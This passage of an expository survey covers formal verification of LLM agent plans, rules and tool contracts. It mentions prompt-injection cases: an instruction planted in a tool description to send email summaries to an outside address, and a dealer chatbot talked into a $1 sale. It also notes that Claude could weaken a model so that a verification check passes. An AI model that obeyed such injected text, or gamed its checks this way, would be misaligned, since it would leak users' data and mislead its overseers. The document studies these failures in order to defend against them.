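Some newer systems run LLM agents in a similar way. In *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), people write a protocol that reads like a document, and the software compiles and runs it. An agent's output starts as a proposal and becomes part of the shared state only after the software checks its format and any conditions for accepting it, such as a person's approval.

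Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid the search for deadlocks. A developer writes one workflow for the whole team, and their system, ZipperGen, derives a separate program for each agent. ZipperGen runs these programs and calls a language model only for individual steps, such as reviewing a plan. One agent decides whether each loop continues, and its program sends that decision to the other agents in the loop. In the survey task, the analyst would learn in each round whether to expect more requests. A machine-checked proof shows that the derived programs can't deadlock, whatever the length of the queues, provided that every loop ends and every model call returns. The workflow language has no locks, so the proof doesn't cover agents competing for a laboratory instrument.

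A language model can also write a ZipperGen workflow while the system is running. In a small arithmetic test, the software accepted all ten of GPT-4.1's workflows at the first attempt, but four gave wrong answers because they calculated the wrong thing, even though their coordination was correct.

In TraceFix's experiment, the mediator, which executed a fixed protocol, had the fewest deadlocks but met every objective in fewer than half the runs because it could not adapt when a tool failed. A BPEL process has the same limitation unless its author has written a fault handler for that failure.

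### What the check leaves out

TLC can finish its search only if the queues can't grow forever, so TraceFix sets a limit, normally three messages per channel. Unlike the SPIN models of the loan process, it treats a fourth message as a violation, so the search doesn't silently drop runs with longer queues. If a protocol passes, its queues never exceed the limit in the model. The drawback is that TraceFix also rejects harmless protocols whose queues exceed the limit, but checking protocols with unlimited queues is undecidable in general.

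The repairs that follow a timeout are more worrying, because Claude may shorten the search by lowering the limit or simplifying the retries in the model while the real agents go on retrying as before. The analyst's fault appeared only when a researcher made a second request, so a model without second requests would have passed the check. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the paired comparison, the verified version did no better than the failed one on one task with timeouts, and only moderately better on another.

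TraceFix checks no liveness properties either. A protocol passes even if a reviewer and a researcher can send a draft back and forth forever, or if one agent can wait forever for a lock. Xia and colleagues leave this out deliberately, because requiring every run to end would forbid a reviewer from repeatedly rejecting a draft, which may be legitimate. The CTL rule AG EF done would fit better, since it allows endless rejection as long as the agents can always still finish. But TLA+ formulas, like LTL formulas, describe single runs and can't express it. An alternative is a fairness assumption that the reviewer eventually accepts.

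Even the deadlock check can miss agents that are stuck, because it looks only for states in which no agent can act. If two agents wait for each other while a third keeps polling for a result that never comes, TLC reports no deadlock.

Agents can obey all four rules and still use outdated information. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives the example of an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight booking. The user changes the date to 21 June, but the agent books the old one. A lock prevents this only if the agent holds it from reading the date until the booking is made. Khan described four faults of this kind in TLA+, and TLC produced an example of each with two agents and at most four operations. Formal proofs linked the specification to the code that manages the agents' shared memory, and showed that two versions of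 that code always prevent the outdated read. The proofs therefore connect the model to the running code for the memory, but not for the agents' own steps. Holding locks while the language model generated its output multiplied costs by up to 2.3. Khan also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

### How far the method scales

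In one lock-only scenario, where developers share a codebase, each extra agent multiplies the number of states by roughly eight. The scenario has 525 states with three agents, about 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven. At that rate, ten agents would produce about a billion states, around the limit that Baier and Katoen gave in 2008 for checkers that store states one by one.

Xia and colleagues report that TLC took less than 60 seconds on every benchmark task and usually less than one. But when they later re-ran one hard manufacturing task with the normal queue limit and two higher ones, it timed out after 300 seconds. It presumably passed earlier with a lower limit or a simpler model.

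Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies they reviewed model-checked an agent's plan with hundreds of actions, which a long programming task may need. TraceFix, which isn't among those studies, has a 97-step counterexample, but those steps are spread across seven agents and cover only coordination. Leaving out the agents' research and writing is a large part of what makes the search feasible.

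Adding agents also makes checking harder in theory. For a single agent, the time to check a CTL rule grows polynomially with the size of the model. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking several agents described separately is PSPACE-complete in the size of their descriptions, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

A single proof can cover any number of agents, so it can avoid the search. Such proofs have needed a lot of expert work, but AI agents now attempt them. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex access to TLC and TLAPS, the proof checker for TLA+. In one example, an agent tries to prove that two nodes never use a shared resource at the same time. It proposes a stronger condition that should hold in every state, corrects it using TLC's counterexamples from small models, and has TLAPS check the proof.

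## Plans and rules written in natural language

BPEL processes, CaMeL programs and LangGraph workflows are all code, so a program with one translation rule for each construct can turn them into a model. Many LLM agents write their plans as lists of English sentences, and organisations write most of their rules in English too. Before a model checker can use either, a person or a language model has to turn the sentences into states, steps and formulas. Even experts make mistakes at this, such as the travel-agency formula whose condition could never be true.

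### A two-step plan as a NuSMV model

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 do the whole translation from English. Given a planning problem, a plan and one worked example, each LLM wrote a NuSMV model and an LTL formula for the goal. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reaches the goal.

The translation has four steps. Suppose two blocks, a and b, are side by side on a table, and a robot hand can move them. The goal is to have a on top of b, and the plan is "Pick up a. Stack a on b."

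1. Each fact becomes a yes-or-no variable. Here these are `holding_a`, `a_on_b`, `hand_empty` and `b_clear`, which means that nothing is on b.
2. The description of the starting situation gives the variables their first values. `hand_empty` and `b_clear` are true, and the other two are false.
3. Each action becomes a set of conditional updates. Picking up a requires an empty hand, and makes `holding_a` true and `hand_empty` false. Stacking a on b requires `holding_a` and `b_clear`. It makes `a_on_b` and `hand_empty` true and the other two false.
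4. A variable called `stage` puts the actions in order. The first action happens at stage s0 and the second at s1, and the model then stays at s2.

The update for `a_on_b`, for instance, makes it true if the stage is s1 and both `holding_a` and `b_clear` are true. Otherwise `a_on_b` keeps its value. The goal formula is `F a_on_b`. The model has a single run, and `a_on_b` is true in its third state, so the plan passes.

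### Results on PlanBench

The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks for language models. Ramani and colleagues simplified its verification task to one question, whether a plan is valid. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 that question directly, without any formal model. All figures are percentages except the times, which are presumably in seconds:

| Model and method | Judged valid | Judged invalid | Unusable | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time |
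|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model checking | 28.1 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 52.1 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 51.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 40.4 | 59.6 | 0 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5, model checking | 50.6 | 42.5 | 6.9 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 96.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 57.6 | 42.4 | 0 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 15.3 |

Precision is the share of plans judged valid that really were. Recall is the share of valid plans that were judged valid, and F1 combines the two. These scores and the accuracy exclude the unusable cases, where NuSMV could not parse the output. If those count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking drops to about 89%. GPT-4o with model checking did worse than calling every plan valid, which would have scored about 56% on the same cases.

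With model checking, GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 3.6% of all plans and wrongly accepted about 0.3%. When asked directly, it made each kind of mistake in about 0.2% of cases. Model checking took three times as long and was no better at catching bad plans. GPT-5 ran at its "low" reasoning setting, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with models from 2026.

A model checker has little chance to be useful on PlanBench, whose plans are lists without branches. Each plan has only one run, which GPT-5 can follow on its own. Model checking is more useful when a plan has thousands of possible runs and a language model may overlook the one that fails.

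A formal model can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. People can read it, correct it and check it against further rules. But NuSMV's answer is guaranteed only for the model GPT-5 wrote, which may not match the plan. If someone has to compare the two before trusting the result, the effort makes more sense for a workflow that will run many times than for a plan that will run once.

### Correct verdicts from unfaithful models

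Ramani and colleagues report that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. They don't say how many, and the number can't be worked out from the accuracy figures, because a flawed model can still produce the correct verdict. For example, if GPT-5 leaves out the rule that picking up a block requires an empty hand, the two-step plan above still passes, as it should. A missing precondition never changes the verdict on a valid plan, and more than half of the test plans were valid.

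A literal version of the four-step translation also has two gaps of its own. The first is that it can pass a plan containing an impossible action. Suppose the plan begins with "Put down c" when the hand isn't holding c. That step can't be carried out, so the plan is invalid. In the model, however, the action's condition is false, so nothing changes and `stage` moves on. The hand then stacks a on b, and the plan passes.

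The second gap is in the formula. F a_on_b requires the goal to hold at some point, while a planning problem requires it to hold when the plan ends. A plan that stacks a on b and then takes it off again would pass. The NuSMV model stays in its last state forever, so a better formula is

F G(a_on_b ∧ ¬failed)

where `failed` is an extra variable that becomes true, and stays true, if the plan attempts an impossible action. GPT-5 accepted very few invalid plans, so either it dealt with such cases on its own or the test contained few of them.

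A solver can also give the right answer for a wrong formula. In an example from *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a translation changes > to <, and the solver reports that the formula is satisfiable, as it does for the correct one. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance. They rank translation that preserves meaning among the most important open problems in making agents safe.

### How faithful current translations are

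A more direct test compares each translation with a correct one. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) does this for PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file describes one situation and its goal. GPT-4o wrote problem files from English descriptions. A parser could read 96.1% of them and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

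Two problem files are hard to compare because the same problem can be written in many ways. One file may state only that a is on b, while another also states facts that this implies. Zuo and colleagues therefore turn each file into a graph of objects and facts, and add every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. The files match if some pairing of their objects makes the two graphs identical.

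The 2024 figure is now badly out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% if the prompt included a worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right with or without the example. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini got 27% right without it and 42% with it.

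LLMs can also translate less formal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in their own words. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and ambiguous wording caused some of the failures.

These tasks are easier than translating an agent's plan. The models received a finished domain file, so they didn't have to work out what each action requires and changes, which GPT-5 had to do on PlanBench. Rosa and colleagues also acknowledge that much of their benchmark text is close in structure to the PDDL it describes. On harder problems involving time and quantities, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced files that passed all automatic checks in 93% to 100% of cases, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. That comparison is strict, so some mismatches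 may be harmless.

In ordinary use there is no reference to compare a problem file with, so Rosa and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini compare each file with the English description. In a manual audit of 24 files, the model agreed with the human judgement on only 13. It accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones.

### Choosing rules from a fixed menu

An LLM can avoid some mistakes if it never writes a formula. In CaMeLoT's third experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract rules from a user's request by choosing from ten forms and filling in the names of tools or facts. Ordinary code then rejects any unknown name and produces the CTL formula. Four of the forms are:

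| Form | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some run calls a | EF call_a |
| All-path existence | Every run calls a | AF call_a |
| Precedence | b is allowed only after a | AG(call_b → a_called) |
| Until | b is forbidden until a occurs | A[¬call_b U a_called] |

Security policies don't cover what the user wants done. If an injected instruction makes an agent stop early, the agent may fail to do its task without breaking any policy. A rule that requires the missing action would catch this.

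To see whether the menu was necessary, Nikolaou and colleagues also had four models write CTL directly for the 97 AgentDojo tasks. A formula counted as valid if its syntax was correct and every name in it existed:

| Method | Tasks with only valid formulas | Valid formulas | Syntax errors | Unknown names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, GPT-4.1 nano | 12 | 182 of 655 | 54 | 419 |
| Direct, GPT-4.1 mini | 79 | 574 of 612 | 16 | 22 |
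| Direct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | 493 of 494 | 0 | 1 |
| Direct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 551 of 554 | 2 | 1 |
| Menu, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 | 182 of 182 | 0 | 0 |

The menu prevents both kinds of error by design. This makes a large difference for GPT-4.1 nano, which invented names in most of its formulas, but almost none for the two Claude models. Haiku wrote more than five formulas per task when it wrote them directly, and about two when it used the menu. The comparison measures only syntax and names, so it doesn't show whether the additional formulas were useful rules or mistakes.

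A rule can pass both tests and still be wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues checked whether the extracted rules required the right state-changing tools, such as those that send a message or move money. The required tools matched exactly in 85 of the 97 tasks. Three more tasks were acceptable because the request made an action conditional. In the other nine, every rule was well formed and used real tools, but the set of required actions was wrong. The score doesn't cover the order of the calls or the values passed to them, so it could miss other errors.

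It is easy to choose the wrong form because "b is allowed only after a" and "b is forbidden until a occurs" mean practically the same thing in English. If an LLM picks the "until" form for such a request, the resulting rule also requires a to happen in every run. CaMeLoT's hand-written rule S1 has the same flaw.

In a final test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote 20 cases, each with a correct plan and a plan that breaks a rule. The extracted formulas accepted all the correct plans, rejected all the others, and were all equivalent to hand-written formulas. The researchers had chosen the cases to match the forms on the menu, so the test shows that the pipeline works when a request fits one of those forms.

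### Two readings of a rule about payments

Sometimes the sentence itself doesn't settle which formula is right. Take the rule "Get approval before large payments", in a company where "large" means more than 10,000. The limit could apply to each payment or to the total paid to one supplier:

- Each payment: G((pay ∧ amount > 10,000) → approved)
- Total: G((pay ∧ total > 10,000) → approved)

Here "total" includes the current payment, and "approved" is true once a manager has agreed. Now suppose an agent plans to pay a supplier's bill in two parts, without asking anyone:

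| Step | Amount | Total | Approved | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment | 6,000 | 6,000 | no | holds | holds |
| Second payment | 6,000 | 12,000 | no | holds | fails |

The plan passes under the first reading and fails under the second. The total is never smaller than the current payment, so any plan that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first. The stricter formula may still be wrong, because a company that pays the same supplier every week may not want a manager to approve every small bill once the total has reached 10,000.

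CaMeLoT's menu wouldn't help choose between the two formulas, because both fit the same form, "a may be called only when φ holds". Requiring a faithful translation wouldn't help either, because both are faithful to the sentence. Somebody has to decide which one the company wants, and a tool's first task is to detect that the sentence can be read both ways.

### Comparing several translations

One way to detect an ambiguous requirement is to translate it into a formula several times and have a solver test whether the formulas are equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this idea in a system called VERIMED. For the payment rule, a solver could also supply the two payments of 6,000 as a case where the formulas give different results, which a manager could judge much more easily than the formulas themselves.

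Amazon uses a similar comparison in Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described it, and a newer version of their paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), gives more detailed results. ARc first has an LLM translate the policy into logical rules. Three LLMs then separately translate each chatbot answer, and a solver compares the translations. By default, ARc approves an answer only if all three translations support the same claim and that claim follows from the policy. If the translations disagree, ARc returns two of them and a case that fits one but not the other.

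An and colleagues tested ARc on questions about policy documents, using correct answers and versions they had altered to make them wrong or incomplete. Each method made 1,689 decisions:

| Method | Answers approved | Wrongly approved | Share of correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 344 | 27 | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, no logic | 435 | 35 | 35.4% |

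They report a "soundness" of 99.4% for the first row, meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and they acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. Among the answers ARc approved, requiring agreement cut the share of wrong ones only from 7.8% to 5.6%. Most of the improvement in soundness came from approving about half as many answers. For a chatbot, a refusal may just mean that a person takes over or the LLM revises its answer. But an agent would not be much use if 85% of its correct plans were refused.

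ARc compares only the translations of the chatbot's answer. It translates the policy once, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake in that translation. The LLMs may also share a misreading. If they all take "large payments" to mean single payments, their translations will agree, and the comparison won't reveal the other reading.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have an LLM turn a sentence into a formula, turn the formula back into English, and then turn that English into a second formula. If a solver finds that the two formulas differ, the method looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. They tested it on two Texas legal codes, one on transportation and the other on parks and wildlife.

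Agreement between the formulas is some evidence that the first is faithful, but they can also agree when the LLM has misread the original sentence. For example, the first payment formula would be translated back as "Get approval before any single payment above 10,000", which leads to the same formula. The only sign that the LLM chose an interpretation is the added word "single", which only a comparison with the original sentence would reveal. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists checking the meaning of a translation as an open challenge.

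### Showing the formula to the person who wrote the rule

The person who wrote a rule can often recognise a wrong interpretation of it, but usually can't read temporal logic. In VeriPlan, a planning assistant by Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 extracts the rules from a user's request and sorts them into categories, each with a template for the formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). It then translates the formulas back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones. A model checker tests the assistant's plan against the ticked rules.

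Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without some of its parts. They rated it less useful and satisfying when they couldn't review the rules. In that version, five gave up after at most two attempts because it had gotten their rules wrong and they couldn't correct it. The study measured the participants' opinions and didn't count how many formulas were right.

Some of the published templates are wrong themselves. One is for the rule that the meatballs can't be cooked until the ingredients are mixed:

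G(¬brown U mix)

The G makes the condition apply at every moment, including when the cook browns the meatballs. If "mix" is true only during the mixing, then "brown" is true and "mix" is false at that moment, so the condition fails. Every plan that mixes first and browns afterwards therefore violates the formula. The intended rule is ¬brown W mix.

Another template is for a robot that cleans until it has finished or its battery is dead:

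G(cleaning U (complete ∨ ¬battery_dead))

The "not" in front of "battery_dead" reverses the rule. While the battery works, the robot doesn't have to clean, but once the battery is dead, the robot must keep cleaning until the job is done or the battery recovers.

A user might not notice either mistake, because the LLM that translates the formula back into English could write something people would normally say about meatballs or robots rather than what the formula means. An and colleagues reduce this risk by putting rules into English with fixed templates, such as "if … then …".

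People also don't intend all their rules to be strict. VeriPlan has a slider for each rule, and lowering it makes the rule less likely to be included in the check. Four participants said they didn't understand what the slider percentages did. In the follow-up system, *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users write rules without templates and label each one hard or soft. A model checker tests the hard rules, and an LLM judges the soft ones. An LLM's opinion may be the best available for a rule like "keep a relaxing pace", because writing it as a formula would require inventing a definition of relaxing.

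Longer documents have problems that don't appear in any single sentence. An and colleagues translated the airline Ryanair's refund policy, which begins with a general statement that passengers who don't take a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned both parts into rules without exceptions:

- (operated ∧ ¬travelled) → ¬refund
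- denied_boarding → refund

The two rules contradict each other for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. An agent that had to obey both would have no acceptable plan for that passenger. ARc detected the contradiction and returned the rules, so a person could add the exception to the first.

The policy also says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Resolving such points took several hours of work. On a test of 62 cases, the review reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers that ARc approved from 25% to 45.5%. About a third of the test cases had not been used in the review.

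He and colleagues also use an LLM to draft the rules and people to review them. The reviewers go through the policy clause by clause, check that there is at least one formula for every rule about changing data that can be enforced from a record of tool calls, and add missing formulas by hand. Plans don't have to be translated, because the planner writes them in a small formal language with states, tool calls and conditions. The review is therefore needed only once for each set of policies and tools, whereas plans in English would need a new translation for every request.

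## Tools whose effects are not specified: the file-deletion example

Even when a plan is already code and a rule has the right formula, a checker can analyze only the effects included in its model, so someone has to describe what each tool does. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives the example of an agent with a `delete_file` tool, which accepts a file name or a pattern in which `*` matches any text. A user asks the agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. To avoid a second call, the LLM plans `delete_file("*.txt")`, which would delete every text file in the folder.

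### Postconditions and frame conditions

Meijer gives both the tool and the plan a contract. The important part here is the postcondition, which describes the situation afterwards. Let F be the set of files before the deletion and F′ the set after it. The tool's postcondition is that every file matching the pattern is gone:

for every file f: f ∈ glob(pattern) → f ∉ F′

Here glob(pattern) is the set of file names that match. The plan's postcondition is that the two files are gone:

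foo.txt ∉ F′ ∧ bar.txt ∉ F′

Both names match `*.txt`, so the second formula follows from the first, and the plan passes. Neither formula mentions any other file. That is the job of a frame condition, which states what stays the same. The name comes from the "frame problem" that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Meijer adds a frame condition to the tool's contract:

for every file f: f ∉ glob(pattern) → (f ∈ F′ ↔ f ∈ F)

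He writes that the `*.txt` plan then fails. With the formulas he gives, it still passes, because extra information about the tool can't invalidate a proof that already worked. The plan needs a frame condition of its own:

for every file f except foo.txt and bar.txt: f ∈ F′ ↔ f ∈ F

If the folder also contains notes.txt, the tool deletes it because its name matches the pattern. The plan's contract requires that file to stay, so this case is the counterexample.

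The tool's frame condition is needed for the careful plan, which deletes foo.txt in one call and bar.txt in the next. Without it, all the checker knows after the second call is that bar.txt is gone. The contract leaves open whether the second call brought foo.txt back, so the checker can't prove even the original postcondition. The four combinations give these verdicts:

| Frame condition in | One call with `*.txt` | foo.txt, then bar.txt |
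|---|---|---|
| Neither contract | passes | fails |
| The tool's contract only | passes | passes |
| The plan's contract only | fails | fails |
| Both contracts | fails | passes |

With no frame conditions, the checker accepts the harmful plan and rejects the careful one.

These frame conditions cover only whether a file exists. In a talk transcribed in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), Meijer describes losing a file, LlvmBackend.kt, while using Claude Code. His slide shows that a Perl command had blanked it. A blank file still exists, so a useful frame condition has to cover the file's contents too.

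A model checker's transition system must include the same information. Three facts are enough to describe this folder: foo.txt exists, bar.txt exists, and some other text file exists. In the NuSMV models of block-stacking plans, every fact kept its value unless an action changed it, so each action had a frame condition by default. This default is safe for block stacking because the puzzle's rules specify everything an action does, but for a real tool it is safe only if someone has written down all of the tool's effects.

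### Generate, verify, then execute

Meijer proposes that agents work in three stages. The language model first writes the whole workflow in a restricted format, using names such as `emails_fetched` for results that don't exist yet. A verifier then checks the workflow against the contracts and a security policy, and the workflow runs only if it passes.

As in CaMeL, an instruction hidden in an email arrives too late to add a step to the plan. But the model reads the tool descriptions before it plans, and an attacker can write one of them. In Meijer's example, the description of the tool that fetches email includes an instruction to also send summaries of all emails to an outside address. A user could also ask for such a step, and the verifier has to catch it in either case.

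For this, Meijer uses a rule that data may not flow from the result of `fetch_email` (the source) to the `body` parameter of `send_email` (the sink) if the recipient is outside the company's domain. In the bad workflow, a summary of the fetched emails goes into the body of a message to the attacker. A program-analysis tool such as CodeQL can follow this path through the code and report it.

The rule works only if someone has labeled one tool as returning private data and the other as a sink, meaning a tool that sends data out. If the agent also has a tool that posts text to a public web page, and nobody has labeled it as a sink, the checker will accept a plan that posts the summary there.

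Meijer develops the idea further in *Return of the Theorem* (2026), writing both the plan and the business rules as Horn clauses, which are statements of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". His example is a customer who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to sell a Chevrolet for $1. The dealer's rules include a minimum price, and a solver searches for a deal that the plan would make and the rules forbid. He acknowledges that companies have to formalize their rules first.

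He also compares the method to proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof of its safety that the recipient checks before running the program. Nada Amin of Harvard and others have published an implementation called Guardians on GitHub. According to clauz3's *Guardians Synergies*, a design note from a related project, Guardians can express rules about data flow, automata that restrict the order of tool calls, and preconditions, postconditions and frame conditions that the solver Z3 checks.

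Meijer calls the scheme "watertight" because an independent checker rejects any false proof, but the checker does not catch a false contract. The clauz3 project checks Python programs written by agents, using short descriptions of the trusted tools. Its *Background And Related Work* acknowledges that a proof is only as reliable as those descriptions. clauz3 needs no explicit frame conditions because it treats the listed effects as complete, so if a description omits an effect, the proof wrongly rules that effect out.

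### An earlier attempt to describe effects

Web services had the same problem, because WSDL left out behaviour. In 2001 researchers funded mainly by DARPA, the US defence research agency, published DAML-S, a language for describing what services do. DAML-S and OWL-S, which succeeded it a few years later, both describe a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For a bookshop, the inputs are a title and a card number, and the output is a receipt. The precondition is that the card is valid, and the effects are that the shop charges the card and the customer owns the book. This separates the information a service returns from the changes it makes. Narayanan and McIlraith's Petri-net models of 2002 started from DAML-S descriptions.

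The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published OWL-S in 2004 as a submission from some of its members, not as a standard, and OWL-S remained largely a research language. In 2007 the W3C adopted a much simpler standard, SAWSDL, which can link parts of a WSDL file to concepts defined elsewhere but has no fields for preconditions or effects.

Incentives probably explain much of this. A provider had to learn a logic-based language and agree with others on a vocabulary for things like "valid card". This work would benefit programs that found and combined services by themselves, but few existed. At most companies, programmers chose a service, read its documentation and wrote the calls by hand. Many providers later moved to simpler web APIs, so even WSDL descriptions became less common.

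LLM agents choose and combine services by themselves, which gives providers one of the incentives they lacked to write formal descriptions of their services. But a language model can also use a tool after reading an English description, so providers still have little reason to write a formal one.

### What today's interfaces can declare

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server offers tools, and the application that runs the agent connects to the server as a client. Ordinary web APIs often have a description in OpenAPI, a format that developers can also convert into tools for agents. The table compares OpenAPI with the MCP specification of July 2026, as set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

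| Information | MCP | OpenAPI |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter types | Required | Yes |
| Result type | Optional, but results must match it if present | Yes, for each response code |
| Possible errors | No list; a failed call returns an error flag and a message | Known errors, though the list may be incomplete |
| Whether the tool only reads | `readOnlyHint` | Implied by the HTTP method: GET should only read |
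| Whether it can destroy data | `destructiveHint` | No field |
| Whether repeating a call is harmless | `idempotentHint` | Implied by the HTTP method: yes for PUT and DELETE, no promise for POST |
| Whether it deals with outside systems | `openWorldHint` | No field |
| Order of calls | No field | Optional links from one call's result to another call; a companion format, Arazzo, describes sequences |
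| Which data changes and which stays the same | In words only | In words only |

MCP gives a checker less information about errors than WSDL did. Its tool definitions don't list declared faults, so a translator can only give every call one general failure branch.

The required order of tool calls is also hard to extract. In the specification's shopping example, `create_basket` must run before `add_item` because it returns an identifier that `add_item` needs. The protocol, however, treats the identifier as ordinary text. A checker can account for the dependency only if someone reads the description and adds the dependency to the model.

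The four hints apply to a tool as a whole. `delete_file` has the same hints whether the call names foo.txt or `*.txt`, so even complete and accurate hints would not reveal the mistake in Meijer's example.

### How far a client can trust the hints

A server's author writes the hints, and the protocol does not guarantee that they are true. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, part of the developer documentation, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. In a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, the maintainers give the example of a server that marks a tool as read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. They recommend network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

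If a hint is missing, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and deals with the outside world. These worst-case defaults give a checker an over-approximation of the tool's effects, but a false hint can let a dangerous plan pass.

The hint about repetition matters because connections fail. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a request over HTTP is lost if the response stream breaks, and the client must send it again with a new identifier. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that pays an invoice but never receives the confirmation. The agent can't tell this case from one in which the payment failed, so it may pay twice if it tries again, leave the invoice unpaid if it assumes success, or get back money it never paid if it orders a refund.

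A model in which every call either succeeds or fails leaves out these runs. To include them, the model must track two facts separately, `paid` for whether the payment happened and `confirmed` for whether the agent knows it did. After a lost response, `confirmed` is false and `paid` can be true or false. A checker can then find the run with two payments.

To prevent that run, the tool must also offer a feature such as an order number that identifies the second attempt as a repeat, or a way to check whether the first attempt worked. Trofimov and Novikov list eight such failures of agent workflows and the capabilities that would prevent each one. MCP's hints can't fully express any of these capabilities.

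### How complete real tool descriptions are

Several studies from 2026 measured how much of this information MCP servers provide. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), all 1,856 tools had a name, a description and an input schema, as the protocol requires. Only 13% declared a result type, and 18% had at least one of the optional hints.

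The share of tools without safety hints evidently depends on which servers a study includes. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports on 400 servers drawn at random from the npm packages in a registry of MCP servers. Fewer than half of them started and answered properly. Safety hints were missing from 58.8% of the tools, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set of servers, so hand-picked samples understate how often hints are missing. However, Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers that clients reach over the internet and found that hints were common.

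These figures measure how often tools have hints, not how often the hints are accurate. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on accuracy in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and had language models read the source code of tools that an automatic filter had flagged as possibly destructive. About 5% of the tools that were actually destructive had a hint describing them as read-only or non-destructive and did not ask for confirmation. An MCP client that trusted these hints would run the tools without asking anyone.

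Descriptions in words can be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and notes that the mismatch needn't be malicious, because developers may change the code and forget to update the description. A language model that derives a contract from such a description will get the contract wrong even if it reads the description correctly.

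### Labels for tools and data

One remedy is to require more structured information. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose that MCP servers provide at least three labels:

- **Capability:** whether a tool can read, write or execute.
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive.
- **Trust level:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted.

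Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

With the labels, a program outside the agent can block private data from reaching any tool that writes to an external system. If it isn't clear whether a piece of data is personal, the program asks the user. Doshi and colleagues modelled this in Alloy, a language whose analyser examines every run up to a fixed length. The analyser quickly found leaks in the model without these rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move an event and notify the participants. Doshi and colleagues had checked only a model and had yet to build the program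 that enforces the rules.

The labels take work to produce. A developer can label the capabilities of `send_email` once, but whether an event's title is private depends on the event, so that label has to arrive with the data while the agent is running. A check made before the run must either treat every title as private, so that any email mentioning one needs confirmation, or leave the decision to a runtime check.

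Rules based on labels or tool names can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest one cautious policy that forbids sending email after listing events, but another of their rules requires emailing the participants after every change. An agent that lists events and then moves a meeting has to break one of these rules.

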